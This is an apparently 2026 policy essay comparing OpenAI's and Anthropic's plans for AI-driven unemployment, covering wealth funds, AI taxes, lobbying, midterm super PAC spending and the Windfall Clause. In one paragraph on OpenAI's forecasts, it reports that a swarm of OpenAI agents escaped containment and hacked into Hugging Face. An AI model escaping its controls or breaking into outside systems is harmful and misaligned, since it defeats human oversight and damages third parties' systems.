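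It does not specify how those shares would get there. If companies donated them or lawmakers collected them as a tax, existing shareholders would bear the cost. If the government bought them, taxpayers would bear it, and AI companies would gain an enormous new buyer for their stock.

Anthropic concedes that the accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years but to only $1,145 in two. Anthropic argues that the accounts therefore have to start before the damage is visible.

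It also reports evidence against some of its own suggestions. Under wage insurance, the government pays people who lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one. A study in the United States found that this got more people back to work, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Tax credits for retaining workers can save jobs in a downturn, but they can also keep unproductive firms in business. Including this evidence is useful to legislators, who would otherwise have to get it from the plan's opponents.

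At 10%, Anthropic's priority is longer unemployment insurance. A program from 1970 already extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it often starts late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic would make the extension automatic and the same in every state. People whose benefits ran out could receive monthly payments for basic needs. Employers fund ordinary unemployment benefits mainly through payroll taxes, so an AI company with few employees would contribute little unless Congress changed the financing.

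At the same level, Anthropic says it would support regulations and incentives that slow displacement at individual firms if jobs disappear faster than the economy can adapt. Of its proposals, this one could cost Anthropic the most, because the rules would reduce demand for its products. Anthropic insists that they apply to everyone, since "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". This is a fair description of competition, but it also means that Anthropic has promised nothing if the government doesn't act.

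The third level has no specified unemployment rate, but Gizmodo presumed that "unprecedented" means above 25%, roughly the peak of the Great Depression. At this level, Anthropic says the country would need new sources of tax revenue and new ways to share it, which might include a basic income (a regular payment to everyone), wealth funds and the sharing of company equity. Anthropic acknowledges that it is less sure of the answers here.

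The missing number matters because the framework proposes new tax bases only at this level, according to the summary in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. One reasonable argument for waiting is that a special tax now might slow growth to meet a need that never arises. But Congress can take years to write a tax law. Anthropic's argument for opening capital accounts early also applies to a wealth fund, which would miss much of the growth in AI companies' value if it started only after mass unemployment.

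An essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published alongside the framework goes slightly further on who would pay. Amodei writes that if job losses turn out to be large and permanent, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a basic income. He gives no rate and does not define a relevant company. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) opened by reporting that he had called on governments to tax AI companies, which is stronger than what he wrote.

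In January he had urged billionaires to support a well-designed tax because otherwise they would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob", according to Fortune (2026). A tax that elected lawmakers wrote without billionaires' help would have plenty of input legitimacy, which comes from participation, even if it were clumsy, though his advice may be sound as a matter of tax design.

The framework came with $200 million for research on public policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship program, together about $1 for every American. Anthropic also says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, including some that private firms do not normally finance, but it names no amount. It announced its much larger gift of shares separately in October. In September it had released *What will our economic future look like?*, a model in which users enter their own predictions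 about AI and see the resulting economy. The model is a tool for estimating the disruption and does not revise the proposals.

The table compares the two plans.

| | OpenAI, April 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When measures start | Benefits expand at thresholds that others would set; the tax and fund ideas have no trigger | At about 5%, about 10% and "unprecedented" unemployment |
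| Wealth | A public wealth fund for all citizens | Capital accounts from the first level; wealth funds and equity sharing as options at the third |
| Income support | Automatic cash, training vouchers and flexible unemployment benefits | Wage insurance, then longer unemployment insurance, then possibly a basic income |
| Work | Trials of a four-day week; a formal say for workers in how employers use AI | Training grants and tax credits for keeping workers; rules that slow displacement in a severe downturn |
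| Who would pay | Investors and companies through taxes; employers for shorter weeks; unsettled for the fund | Government for most measures; "relevant companies" or investors for a basic income |
| Who would decide | Lawmakers, who would work out the fund's seed money together with AI companies | Congress, the states and federal agencies |
| What is open | Tax rates and base; the fund's size, management and voting rights | The third threshold; the source of AI shares for the accounts; the rate and base of Amodei's tax |
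| The company's own commitment | Research grants, model credits and discussions | $350 million, and an unquantified offer to help fund the responses |

### What a wealth fund would pay each person

In July 2026 Altman was reportedly floating a possible size for OpenAI's wealth fund. Every leading AI company would give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). The Trump administration was also interested in public stakes, but a month earlier there was no legal mechanism for them, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

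The nearest precedent is the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. The government acquired 9.9% of the company in August 2025 by converting grants into shares, according to Tom's Hardware. But Intel got public money for its stock, whereas AI companies would give theirs for free under Altman's idea.

Such a stake pays each citizen rS/N a year, where S is the value of the fund's assets, r is the fraction paid out each year, and N is the number of people who share the money equally. For example, a $2.5 trillion fund that pays out 4% a year would distribute $100 billion. Divided among 340 million people, that is about $294 each, or less than $25 a month.

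Smaller funds pay proportionally less. The second row below uses Anthropic's value after its first day of trading and the valuation OpenAI was seeking in December.

| What the fund holds | Value | Payment per person per year at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | $5 |
| 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic at their later valuations | $150 billion | $18 |
| A larger stake, for comparison | $1 trillion | $118 |
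| The example above | $2.5 trillion | $294 |
| Sanders's proposed fund, as his office values it | $7 trillion | $824 |

The first figure comes from The Next Web (2026), which valued a 5% holding in OpenAI at $42.6 billion. None of these payments would be enough to live on, and the first is very small. Sanders's office promises $1,000 a year from its fund, which implies a payout rate of nearly 5%.

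Supporters of a small stake can reply that it would grow. Suppose shares in both companies rise 20% a year and the fund sells 4% of its holdings each year to pay citizens. The $150 billion stake would reach $2.5 trillion in about 20 years. The two companies would then be worth about $115 trillion together, more than twice what Altman thought all American companies were worth in 2021. That could happen if AI transforms the economy as completely as he expects, but a worker who loses a job in 2027 would wait about 20 years for the yearly payment to reach $294.

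The fund could instead pay fewer people. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, and $100 billion would give each of them nearly $5,900 a year. But someone would have to decide who had lost a job to AI and who had lost one for another reason. Equal payments to everyone would avoid that decision.

The payout rate is also a political choice. Alaska's oil-funded wealth fund holds over $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The fund holds about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, so the dividend was less than 1% of each resident's share. A national fund of the same size per person would need about $41 trillion.

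Altman's $13,500 was so much larger because he planned to hand out the whole of each year's tax, while a fund meant to last pays out only a small part of what it owns. A fund paying out 4% a year would need about $84 trillion to give 250 million adults the same amount.

A basic income of $1,000 a month for 340 million people would need $102 trillion, or else $4.1 trillion a year in taxes or borrowing. A proposal from Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, also faces this funding problem. The same summary quotes him as saying that "Universal HIGH INCOME" checks from the federal government are the best answer to unemployment caused by AI, but in that statement he doesn't explain where the money would come from.

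American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so a payout of $100 billion would replace less than 1% of wages.

A fund of AI shares would also carry risks that a tax would not. Shares that pay no dividends produce no cash until the fund sells them, and their price can fall. Fortune (2026) argued that owning part of AI companies does not make them pay for the disruption they cause. The value of a public stake depends on the companies' profits, which may have little to do with how many people their products put out of work.

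### Taxes on robots, tokens and computing power

OpenAI's "taxes related to automated labor" resemble a robot tax, which charges companies for machines that do people's work. Bill Gates has advocated one. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, told the GovAI seminar in 2022 that Gates's version was "a really bad idea", because he could not tell what counts as a robot. Washing machines and Microsoft Windows also save labor. Governments also subsidize investment in equipment, and taxing that equipment would work against the subsidy.

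One idea on Anthropic's 2025 list avoids the problem of defining a robot. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center argues that American tax law already favors machines over people. A business can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once, but it faces restrictions when it deducts the cost of training its staff. She would let businesses deduct training costs in full at once too. This would reduce government revenue, whereas a robot tax would raise some.

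Gale liked Altman's tax on companies and land much better, and thought both were good targets. But he worried that it would be hard to administer, because people might move their money into assets it did not cover, such as gold, art and yachts. Altman answered that a tax on companies is easier to run than a wealth tax on people, because companies have a share price.

Other proposals would tax AI directly. A token is a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Anthropic summarizes, think a tax on tokens sold to end users might be desirable as long as people consume most of what the economy produces, even if their work matters less. If AI systems came to consume much of it, a token tax on people would miss most of the activity. Governments might then do better to tax compute,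 the chips and other hardware on which AI runs. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a compute tax would distort investment, but think it could become the only way left to capture some of the gains.

However, a token is a poor measure of value. A tax per token is the same for a spam email as for a medical diagnosis of the same length, and developers divide text into tokens in different ways. A tax on the price of the service would avoid both problems, but it would closely resemble an ordinary sales tax.

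The Tax Foundation, a think tank, opposes token and compute taxes altogether. It argues in Fortune (2026) that they penalize the adoption of new technology and reverse a long shift toward broad taxes on income or consumption. It adds that existing taxes will reach much of the wealth from AI. Investors may owe capital gains tax when they sell their shares, and property taxes on data centers have already helped Loudoun County, Virginia, lower its residents' tax burden. Capital gains tax is less effective for founders who keep their shares, because it is due only when they sell.

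ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) disputes the premise behind all of these taxes. The tax base would erode only if labor's share of income fell sharply and stayed low for years. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, considers that highly unlikely because displaced workers usually find other jobs. Anthropic's own framework cites evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in exposed occupations, which is far less severe than a collapse in wages. But past recoveries are a less reliable guide if AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

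Much of the disagreement about timing would disappear if economists knew whether work will stop being the main source of income. A compute tax is a bad way to raise money while most income still comes from work, but it might be among the few ways left if very little does. Gale limited his own advice similarly, telling the seminar that he did not know what the right policy would be if labor income went to zero.

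## Should AI companies draft social policy? The arguments premise by premise

Anyone may publish a policy paper, but OpenAI and Anthropic also claim that they have a responsibility to propose policies and that governments would do well to listen. Their defence, pieced together from their own statements, has four premises.

1. AI companies know early what is coming. OpenAI bases its paper on "the shifts we expect" and "the potential risks we foresee".
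2. Governments are slow. They "need time to build the capacity" to deal with AI, Anthropic (2026) wrote in July, so they have to start now.
3. Those who cause a disruption owe help in meeting it. AI companies "have a responsibility to help ensure the technology serves the public good", Anthropic said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026).
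4. A published proposal is only an input, which the democratic process may reject. OpenAI says it does not have "all, or even most of the answers", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches*.

If a proposal is only an input, the companies may publish it whether or not they have special knowledge. Their knowledge, the debt they owe and the slowness of governments are meant as reasons for lawmakers to give it extra weight.

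Gardels, the most sympathetic outside reader, bases his case mainly on how slowly governments act. But he wants politicians to turn the company's ideas into policies that serve the general interest. Few critics would object if that happened. Most of them think that the companies' premises are weaker than they look, or that the companies do much more than publish proposals.

### Inside knowledge and the sales pitch

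Developers do learn some things before anyone else. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic knew what the model could do before giving outsiders access.

But a company can know what a model can do without knowing how employers will respond to it, or which tax or benefit would help the people they dismiss. In 2022, Altman called his own economic and policy predictions "probably bad". OpenAI's paper also makes little use of inside information. Anyone who had read the existing literature could have proposed a wealth fund or portable benefits. The economist Lucia Velasco, quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, said that most of the paper's proposals were not new and that its main headings had framed every major discussion of AI governance since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

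Some critics also suspect that AI companies' forecasts serve as advertising. A company that predicts its technology will replace much human labor is, in effect, telling investors that it may collect part of what employers now pay in wages. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of artificial general intelligence "conveniently advances the interests of the companies claiming to build it". Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank on the free-market right, raises the same suspicion in *Welcome to the Machine*, citing *The Economist* for the point that alarm can make commercial sense for dominant firms. Sometimes a forecast is hard to distinguish from an advertisement. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, a later paper about how AI agents could let more people start businesses, uses the number of people on ChatGPT as its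 evidence for the size of the opportunity.

A company's forecast can be correct even if it serves the company's interests. In April, Salvaggio accused OpenAI of steering attention away from its present systems and toward "imaginary problems". OpenAI's paper proposed, among other things, preparing response plans for AI systems that escape control. Within months, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Rozen (2026) recounts in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*.

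Predicting mass unemployment is also a poor way to win over voters. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, says in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) that the companies underestimated how much people despise data centers and AI systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

Lawmakers can check these forecasts against other evidence, as they would the testimony of any interested witness, but the companies hold much of that evidence. Anthropic's proposal to make AI companies report how customers use their systems would therefore be more useful to a legislature than the company's predictions about unemployment.

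### Slow governments, and who slowed them

The complaint about slow governments fits Congress better than it fits the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the bill on audits and incident reports, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would also have required developers of the most advanced models to submit safety plans, made them liable for catastrophic harms, protected whistleblowers and created a public computing cluster. According to *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026), OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it threatened AI's growth and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it too. A company's claim to be filling a gap in the law is weaker if it helped stop a law that would have filled that gap.

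OpenAI's 2026 paper asks for less than SB 1047, the California bill the company opposed in 2024, though critics often say it asks for the same thing. SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory, whereas OpenAI wants to develop standards and prepare "for a future where a narrow set of highly capable models" requires audits. None of the paper's twenty headline ideas mentions liability or whistleblowers. So OpenAI didn't contradict itself much by opposing the bill and later publishing the paper, but it also can't claim that it now supports what California nearly enacted.

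Salvaggio's charitable reading was that OpenAI objected to a single state making the rules. *AI in America*, the blueprint OpenAI published in January 2025, gives that reading some support, because it called for common-sense rules that "apply nationwide". But it also proposed that companies join a voluntary federal program to test their models and that, in return, federal law would preempt, or displace, state rules on the same risks. A company would have escaped binding state law by joining a program it was free to decline, which is difficult to reconcile with a wish for more oversight.

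OpenAI then changed its position. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, it at first supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, after its employees complained, it dropped that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. It also suggested that SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and a later California law, SB 53, could set the standard for federal legislation. This is the clearest case of OpenAI's conduct coming to match its statements, and its employees seem to deserve some of the credit.

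The European evidence is thinner. Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, cites an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. They found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon shaped the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, and that the resulting code was weaker on copyright and discrimination. Companies ordinarily comment on draft codes that will apply to them, so the significance of this finding depends on how much of the weakening they caused. Nemitz also recalls that Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Altman may have meant this as a threat, or he may have been describing what a company has to do when it can't obey the law.

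Some of Nemitz's case is about Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner. OpenAI says in its paper that data centers should "pay their own way" for energy. In the same month, Investigate Europe and other outlets reported that Microsoft and a trade group had secured a clause in EU law that keeps the environmental figures for individual data centers secret. Nemitz reasonably asks how the public could check who pays without those figures, but he offers no evidence that OpenAI took part in the lobbying.

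By the same test, Anthropic's public record is more consistent. It has supported state transparency laws, and it wants governments to be able to fine developers and to slow or block dangerous models. Rozen reports that Dario Amodei has called federal preemption of state rules "too blunt", and the company has given money to a group that opposes preemption. A harder test would come if a government blocked one of Anthropic's own models.

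Nemitz suspects that rules of this kind would build a "regulatory moat" of requirements that only rich incumbents can afford to meet. He points out that OpenAI wants stronger controls on certain models and freedom for developers of less powerful ones. This counts against his suspicion, because a rule that covers only the most powerful models wouldn't affect small developers until they tried to build a powerful model themselves.

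### What a company that causes disruption owes

If a factory pollutes a river, its owners owe money for the cleanup and an honest account of what they dumped, but it doesn't follow that they should draft the water law. AI companies could likewise pay their share and open their data without proposing any policy, so the duty to help supports those contributions more strongly than it supports policy proposals.

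Proposing ideas requires little sacrifice from a company, though one could argue that good ideas are also a form of help and that a company with hundreds of researchers has some to offer. Salvaggio observes that OpenAI's paper gives companies responsibility for testing models before release and leaves most of what happens afterwards to the public. He also says that OpenAI, which now wants public institutions to expand work on controlling future systems, once promised 20% of its computing power to its own team doing similar work, delivered 1–2% on aging hardware, and later dissolved the team.

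One of OpenAI's twenty ideas is to give the public structured ways to influence how AI systems behave. "OpenAI could implement this tomorrow", Salvaggio writes. Consulting the public would not lose OpenAI many sales, and neither would giving its own employees a formal say in how the company uses AI. Competition, the usual excuse, is therefore a poor one for not doing either, though it is a good excuse for not slowing the sale of products that replace workers.

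Nemitz also objects to OpenAI's use of the Progressive Era and the New Deal as precedents. Workers and voters won those reforms against fierce resistance from industry, and the results were binding, whereas he finds OpenAI's proposals mostly voluntary. OpenAI would encourage trials of a 32-hour week, for example, while German carmakers have a 35-hour week under binding agreements with unions. He is right about the working week and about the wealth fund, whose seed money OpenAI leaves to cooperation between policymakers and companies. But he passes over the tax proposals, and a higher tax on capital gains or corporate profits would be as compulsory as the New Deal reforms were.

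### Omissions and research money

A legislature can reject every idea in a company's paper and still debate the questions the company chose. Nemitz says that OpenAI never mentions enforcement of antitrust law (the law against monopolies), data privacy protections, or the imbalances of power that AI companies are creating. He is right that the list of twenty ideas omits antitrust. But he overstates the omission of privacy and power, since OpenAI wants verification systems that preserve privacy and says it will have failed if AI ends up controlled by a few.

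The lack of antitrust policy in OpenAI's list is a good example of agenda-setting. Lawmakers who start from that list can debate how to share the profits of a few enormous companies, but they won't find the idea that those companies should be smaller. The AI Now Institute wants that idea to be the main subject. It is much more interested in whether OpenAI's power, combined with Microsoft's, is good for society than in whether ChatGPT is useful.

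No company has a duty to argue for its own breakup, and readers can see what a published paper leaves out, which makes publishing better than private lobbying. Other people can also supply what is missing, as Nemitz and the AI Now Institute have done. This helps only if lawmakers hear them, and their attention is limited. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, likens choosing which problems to tackle first to triage, and finds that industry competes with think tanks, charities and academics to influence that choice.

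When one side wins that competition for long enough, the result can be regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to control. The economist George Stigler thought this was the normal outcome and wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper that quotes him, lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and a concentration of resources. AI meets all three. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, because a regulator who has to ask the companies what their models can do will tend to see the problem as they do. OpenAI itself warns against regulation that entrenches incumbents through capture. The warning shows that the company knows about the danger, but doesn't reduce it.

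AI companies can set the policy agenda less visibly by funding research than by publishing a policy paper. OpenAI offers grants of up to $100,000, as well as model credits, for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas". Anthropic has a $200 million research fund, enough for 2,000 grants of $100,000, and has written the fund's research agenda. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, says in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that it also wants to turn taxes on capital, levies on windfall profits and public wealth funds into designs that people can test.

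Suppose fifty economists take grants from AI companies to design wealth funds, and two find money to study whether to break up the largest of those companies. Even if all fifty-two are honest, Congress would receive many detailed wealth-fund designs and almost nothing on breakups. Lawmakers who wanted an independent opinion of the funds might also struggle to find an expert who had not taken company money.

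The defence of the grants is that somebody has to pay for the work, and that company money can produce results a company won't like. A study of windfall taxes, for example, might recommend a large one on OpenAI. OpenAI also invites people to refine or "challenge" its ideas. Whether the grants buy influence will depend mainly on who picks the recipients, whether recipients may publish whatever they find, and whether people who reject the companies' basic assumptions get funded.

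### The money in the midterms

A lawmaker can ignore an industry's policy paper without risk, unless people in that industry can pay for a campaign to remove her. Two networks of AI-funded groups campaigned in the 2026 midterm elections, largely through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they work independently of the candidates.

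| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without a strong federal standard |
| AI industry money | $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | $40 million from Anthropic, barred from use in elections; $1 million from Dario Amodei personally |
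| Passed to campaigning committees | $20 million for Democratic races and $20 million for Republican ones | $24.3 million to three committees |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The totals for donations and transfers come mostly from federal filings that Koltai examined for Bellingcat, an investigative outlet, in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026). The Public First network's position on preemption is from Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The figures for the Bores race are from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Sledge counted slightly less from the filings, a total of $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries.

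Bores, a New York legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In June he lost his Democratic primary for Congress to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Around the same time, Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against Bores. The spending makes more sense as a warning to other legislators than as an attempt to change New York's law. Sledge says the new single-issue super PACs work this way, by raising large sums and punishing candidates who favor regulation.

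The money had little visible effect in the general election. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. The most they spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of the money spent in races where it could have made a difference went to candidates who lost.

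That gives only limited support to the defence's claim that democracy can reject an input, because influence built on backing safe candidates and on politicians' fear can survive election losses, though heavy enough losses weaken it. White describes how cryptocurrency groups spread small sums among candidates who are certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves the groups' record. She thinks much of their power comes from politicians' fear of them. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

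Voters also often didn't know what they were being asked to reject. Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns, and many of the ads do not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Committees on the Public First side ran similar ads in Texas. People can't reject an AI policy they haven't been told about, and this counts against both networks equally.

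Whether OpenAI has behaved as it said it would is disputed. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans' donations were personal, and that no outside group speaks for it. The filings Koltai cites are consistent with this, since they name the Brockmans and not the company. But Transformer reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave advice when Leading the Future was being set up. It also reports that the head of an affiliated nonprofit described OpenAI as one of his funders and said that corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company paid. Filings can't settle the matter, because the nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors.

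Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, lawmakers receive conflicting messages. Brockman signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on OpenAI's behalf, but he and his wife also gave $25 million to a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Rozen cites a *New York Times* report that the couple have since backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

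Anthropic says its $40 million went to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of that network, solely for public education and policy work. The sums are consistent with this. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic. Other donors had therefore given about $60 million, more than enough to cover the $24.3 million that went to campaigning committees. But if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donations on elections. Anthropic can therefore still influence campaigns, even though the restriction keeps its own dollars out of them. Public First Action also doesn't have to name its donors, although it wants AI companies to be more transparent.

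### Critics from the left and the right

Some critics would dislike OpenAI's plan whoever had written it. Salvaggio calls it marketing copy, partly because of what it says. In one section, OpenAI asks policymakers to help workers start companies by letting AI handle the overhead, but gives no role to state or federal government. Salvaggio calls that a product pitch. The paper also moves straight from the "Right to AI" to expanding the power supply that AI needs. His charge fits those passages well, but not the proposal to tax capital gains, which doesn't promote a product.

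Futurism's *Market Intelligence* objects that a wealth fund would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, when governments could expand unemployment insurance instead. OpenAI proposes both the fund and expanded unemployment insurance, and its fund would hold shares in companies that use AI as well as those that build it. That spreads the risk somewhat, though a crash in AI stocks would probably hurt many of the companies that use AI too.

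Ericson, Carli and colleagues make a deeper, anti-capitalist critique in *AI Policy for Whom?*. They argue that AI policy in general, including the EU's, takes markets and growth for granted and puts responsibility on individuals, for instance by asking them to consent to data collection they can't realistically understand. They want social well-being, redistribution and democratic control over technological infrastructure to come first. Their 2025 critique predates OpenAI's paper and applies only partly to it, since the paper proposes a public wealth fund and taxes on capital, which are forms of redistribution. But while OpenAI would share the returns on AI with everyone, it would leave decisions about the models and data centers with companies. People who think companies should make those decisions will not see this as a flaw, and a company's authorship of the plan doesn't show that they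 are wrong.

CEI attacks from the opposite side. Crews thinks the real danger is "the entanglement of business and government". He argues that subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships tend to favor a few dominant firms while smaller ones struggle with the paperwork, and that benefits governments introduce as temporary rarely go away.

A wealth fund might create entanglement by paying citizens from AI shares, because any law that lowers AI profits would also lower their payments and give them a reason to oppose it. If a $2.5 trillion fund paid each person $294 a year, a rule that cut the fund's value by 10% would reduce each payment by about $29 a year. Few people would fight a safety law over that amount, but many might if the payments were large enough to live on.

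Crews's remedy would limit the state's role in the industry but would still let the industry's interests influence policy. He would preempt state over-regulation, make sure data centers get the power they need, and stop the federal government from steering the industry. AI companies have asked for the first two themselves.

### The same paper from a union

Some of the familiar complaints about company policy papers apply to interest groups in general. Suppose a union of call-center workers had published the same twenty ideas as OpenAI. The taxes would be just as vague and the fund just as exposed to the stock market. The union would also have a conflict of interest, because it would want to protect its members' jobs even where automation benefited everyone else. It might also have spent heavily on elections, since unions, like companies, may give unlimited money to super PACs.

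| Objection | What it tells against | Would a union or think tank face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague taxes, a volatile fund, entanglement of business and state | The content | Yes, in full |
| No mention of antitrust | The content, and the author's influence if lawmakers hear few others | Yes, though fewer lawmakers may be listening |
| Conflict of interest | The author's influence | Yes, for a union's members or a think tank's donors |
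| The forecast sells the product | The author's influence | Only weakly, since alarm can also attract members and donors |
| Funding the research that judges the plan | The author's influence | Yes, if it funds outside research |
| Words and conduct diverge | The author's credibility | Yes, if it lobbies against what it proposes |
| Election spending | The author's influence | Yes |
| Holding the evidence and setting the pace of change | The author's influence | No |

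The complaint that nobody elected the author applies at least as strongly to a think tank as to OpenAI. It applies less to a union, because union members usually elect their leaders and some of those members stand to lose their jobs.

None of the objections to an author's influence shows that a proposal is bad. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called OpenAI's paper "a real improvement" on its earlier, vaguer ones, and a legislature could adopt the paper's better ideas while discounting their source. Discounting the source helps less with the problem in the last row of the table. Unlike a union, which can't bring about the unemployment it wants the government to insure against, OpenAI and Anthropic help decide how soon their models can do a call-center worker's job. They can also keep releasing those models while Congress considers their proposals.

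## When a company gives away its own wealth

When an AI company gives away its own wealth instead of paying a tax, it sets the amount, usually picks the recipients, and can often reverse its decision. A company can most easily promise a share of enormous profits before it has any, so people who design these schemes have worked hardest on making the promise binding.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a contract, well in advance, to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount a company owes depends on its annual profit as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar figures below assume a gross world product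 of $120 trillion.

| Annual profit as a share of world product | In dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would donate about $251 billion, a little over a tenth of its profit. No company today earns close to that much. If Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion is 25 times the yearly profit that investors eventually expect, they expect $70 billion a year, and the company would owe nothing at that level.

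The proposal relies on companies signing while the windfall is still unlikely. A company that sees a 1% chance of ever owing $251 billion gives up about $2.5 billion on average, and may get goodwill from employees, governments and the public in return. Once the chance reaches 50%, signing costs about $125 billion on average.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American courts usually defer to directors on philanthropy, even if shareholders object that directors have no right to sign away profits. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, expressly allows corporate donations. In 1969 a Delaware court asked only whether a company's gift was reasonable, and used the tax code's limit on deductible corporate gifts as a guide. That limit is now 10% of taxable income, so the precedent offers less support for a 50% bracket. The directors of a public benefit corporation probably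 have more freedom to give, because the law requires them to consider more than profit.

Enforcement is a bigger problem than legality. Humanity can't sue for breach of contract, so the contract has to name someone who can, and that party might face the richest company in history. The company would also have years to prepare, and could lower its reported profits by reinvesting them or move its best business to an affiliate that never signed. A legislature can respond to such avoidance by amending the tax law, but the other party to a contract can't rewrite it alone. A rival that refused to sign would keep all its profits, which could help it outspend the companies that signed.

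Even a perfectly enforced clause mostly determines how much a company gives, so someone still has to decide who receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### OpenAI's profit cap

A year earlier, in 2019, OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. It said it expected lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion, so if the stake was worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. This avoided one weakness of the Windfall Clause, because the nonprofit had a claim to the surplus and also controlled the company.

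But *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. Investors then pressed for its removal. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in 2025, said the round could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI would instead have "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

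His reasoning is only partly convincing. If competition keeps every company's profits modest, nobody reaches the cap, and abolishing it makes little difference to the nonprofit or to investors. Yet investors cared enough about abolishing it to make their funding conditional on it. They may partly have wanted a simpler structure that could one day list on a stock exchange.

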